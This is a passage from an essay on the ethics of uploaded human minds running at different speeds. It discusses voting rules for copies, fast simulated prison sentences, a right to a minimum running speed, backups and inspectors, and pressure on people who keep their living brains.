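| Each upload made one copy | Yes, 8–6 | Yes, 8–6 | No, 6–4 |
| One upload ran at s = 1,000 | No, 6–4 | Yes, 1,003–6 | No, 6–4 |

Many people think that those whom a decision affects most should have the most say. That supports counting subjective years, because the fast upload would live with the power station for a thousand years in every clock year. But the upload's owner could increase its voting power by renting more hardware, so the rule would amount to selling votes. John Stuart Mill's Victorian proposal to give educated people extra votes would have a similar weakness, since an upload at s = 1,000 could complete a three-year degree in 26 hours.

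Giving each mind one vote keeps faster minds from getting extra votes, but it doesn't stop anyone from gaining votes by copying minds. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* predicted that a society with this rule would have to restrict copying severely or deny most copies the vote. Bostrom and Shulman also think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, governments must either change the voting system or regulate the production of minds.

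Under the third rule, a person's copies share her one vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. This rule is the hardest of the three to exploit, but it becomes less fair as copies grow apart. After one clock year at s = 1,000, a copy has lived a thousand years and may disagree with its original about nearly everything, yet if there are 999 other copies, it has only a thousandth of a vote. The rule also doesn't cover a mind raised from infancy in a simulation, because it has no original. A workable system might give each separated copy a full vote after a long period, measured in clock time so that nobody could shorten it by running faster, and limit how many copies could qualify.

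*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's whole approach as too conservative. It compares their list to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the declaration's basic categories no longer apply. This criticism is stronger for voting than for most subjects, because every rule in the table depends on what counts as one person. A right not to be tortured is less vulnerable to it, since that right protects a copy as well as an original.

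Fast uploads would have more political influence even under a perfect way of counting votes. A six-week election campaign would give an upload at s = 1,000 about 670,000 waking hours, enough to write that many voters a personal letter, spending an hour on each. Bostrom and Shulman expect free speech to need adjusting for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can do with their money.

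### A thousand-year sentence in a working day

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, considered how technology might make the severest prison sentences harsher. She was responding to the case of a couple sentenced to life, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering a four-year-old boy they had starved and beaten. One of her suggestions was to upload a criminal's mind and run it at s = 1,000,000. The upload could serve a thousand-year sentence in about eight and a half hours, then spend a few more hours, which it would experience as several centuries, in rehabilitation. This would cost taxpayers much less than keeping someone alive in prison for a thousand years.

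Roache later added a note saying that she did not advocate these punishments. She also doubted that uploading would ever be a practical punishment, because courts would first have to know that the upload was the criminal and not a copy. If it were a copy, the state would have created a new mind in order to punish it for something it had not done.

Many people find the idea monstrous even if the right person serves the sentence. One of Roache's readers pointed out that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, and that Britain rejects them because the state should not inflict so much suffering on anyone, whatever they have done. Roache replied that she also rejected torture and "an eye for an eye", but thought the harshest sentences could be made more unpleasant without becoming inhumane. A thousand-year sentence is hard to justify on those terms, because it lasts more than twelve 80-year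 lifetimes, and by the end the prisoner might barely remember the crime or who they were when they committed it.

Speed would also remove safeguards that ordinary prisoners have. If a lawyer found new evidence an hour after the sentence began, the prisoner would have served 114 years. If a guard took five minutes to notice abuse or a fault in the simulated cell, the prisoner would have endured it for nine and a half years. The low cost of simulated imprisonment is also a danger, because the expense of ordinary prisons gives governments at least some reason not to impose very long sentences.

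A fast sentence could be merciful if it were short. At s = 1,000, a thief could serve a year in under nine hours and go home to her children the same evening, without losing her job or flat. She would experience a year away from her family, though they would be without her for less than a day. Prison would no longer keep dangerous people away from the public for long, so fast sentences would suit offenders who were unlikely to hurt anyone on their release.

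Judges would have to state the speed at which a prisoner's mind runs as well as the length of the sentence. A prisoner sentenced to ten years of clock time and run at s = 0.001 would experience less than four days before release.

### Slowing, pausing and a right to a minimum speed

Slowing a mind down need not hurt it. If its simulated surroundings slowed too, an upload running at s = 0.001 would notice nothing until it dealt with the outside world and found that 40 years of a friend's life had passed in about two weeks of its own. A paused upload loses no subjective time, but if it woke after 40 years, it would have missed just as much of its friend's life. The harm in both cases is missed friendships, work and chances to object, which is more like the harm of a long coma than of an injury.

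*Ethics of brain emulations*, by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sandberg (2014), suggests that this kind of isolation could threaten an upload's rights. Hanson's *Random Rights Are Bad* quotes the central passage. Sandberg argued that human rights usually depend on dealing with other people and with institutions, and that an upload running at a very different speed might be unable to do either. He concluded that uploads need access to real-time interaction if they are to enjoy human rights. He also thought they might have a right to communicate with the world outside their simulation, because events there could affect them. Gizmodo, reporting on a talk he gave, used the term "time-rate rights" for access to real-time interaction.

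Hanson objected that such a right could harm the uploads it was meant to help. He compared it to a law requiring every food truck to provide waiters, tablecloths and window seats, which would put the trucks out of business and leave diners with only expensive restaurants. At the prices assumed earlier, a compulsory minimum of s = 1 would raise the cost of running an upload that would otherwise run at s = 0.001 from $2 an hour to $1,001. Some uploads would then never run, including some that would have been glad to live slowly.

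A commenter on the post replied that uploads who preferred to run slowly could waive the right. The law would then only stop other people from forcing them to run slowly. This answers the food-truck comparison quite well, but it relies on free consent, and an upload that cannot afford to run faster has little choice. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that consent may not protect digital minds if someone has designed them to give it, or if one unusually compliant mind agrees to bad terms and then copies itself many times.

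A cheaper rule would give every upload a right to some hours at normal speed, so that it could see friends, consult a lawyer and vote. Ten hours a month would bring its monthly cost to about $11,500, compared with $1,500 at s = 0.001 and $730,000 at s = 1. This would preserve most of what Sandberg wanted to protect, though the upload would still fall behind its friends between visits.

Switching an upload off also raises the question of whether anyone will switch it on again. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether to end or indefinitely store an emulation whose existence was not worth experiencing. Storage leaves open the possibility of a later cure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, suggests that death could be a matter of degree for minds with backups, depending partly on how old the backup is. A fast upload's backups go out of date quickly. If its computer failed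 just before the nightly save, an upload at s = 1,000 would lose 2.7 subjective years. Its operator would have to save it every 86 seconds to limit the loss to a subjective day.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that protecting emulated minds is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. The effect of speed on abuse supports this, since the owner of a computer inspected once a month could mistreat an upload at s = 1,000 for 82 subjective years between visits. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors with full access to private computers, which would report any crime and then delete their memories of everything else. Such inspectors could run as fast as the minds they protected, but people would have to accept far more surveillance of their computers than they do now.

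### People who stay as they are

Uploading would probably be expensive at first, so the rich would get the advantages of speed first. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, raise a similar concern about accuracy. They expect companies to offer several grades of emulation, and perhaps only the wealthy could afford the best, although competition might bring prices down. They call for legal and ethical standards, including a minimum set of tests of how closely an upload matches the original person.

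Their proposal covers accuracy but not speed, though a customer might have to trade one for the other. Linssen and Koene note that halving an emulation's time step usually makes it more accurate but doubles the computing it needs. On a fixed budget, the customer would then have to run at half the speed. An upload with little money that was competing for work might accept being a less accurate copy in order to run faster, so a standard that ignored speed would miss one of the main pressures on accuracy.

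People who kept their living brains would feel pressure to upload. An accountant whose rivals worked at s = 1,000 might have to upload or leave the profession, so her consent would mean less than it seemed to. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure from employers, governments and families to modify one's mind, and suggest stricter standards for informed consent. They also suggest that a saved earlier version of a digital mind could review each change and veto it. This safeguard would help people who had already uploaded and were considering further changes, but the first decision to upload would still be the hardest to reverse.

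People who refused to upload could lose political influence, even with equal votes, if uploads made the important decisions among themselves at high speed. According to one commenter on Hanson's post, Hanson argues that uploads should be as free to do this as rich people are to move to a private island the poor can't visit, even if the poor can't afford to run at those speeds. The comparison works for private social life but is less convincing for a parliament, because slower people would have to obey the laws that fast uploads passed. A country could let uploads live at any speed they liked and still require its legislature to debate at ordinary human speed (s = 1).

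The case for allowing voluntary enhancement is still strong. Governments let people gain an advantage through education, computers and private tutors, and others often benefit from the results. A ban on fast uploads would deprive patients of any medicines the uploads might have helped discover, and would stop dying people from choosing the only form of survival open to them. Bostrom and Shulman think everyone should eventually have access to a "fantastically good life", including the option of becoming something more than human.

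This argument is weakest where one person's gain is another's loss. For example, an upload that spends a thousand subjective years preparing a lawsuit against a neighbour with a living brain leaves her worse off. Governments could deal with many such cases by regulating the contest rather than the upload, for instance by paying for a fast lawyer to represent the neighbour. They would also have to support people who lost their jobs to uploads. Shulman and Bostrom point out that societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, citing the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.
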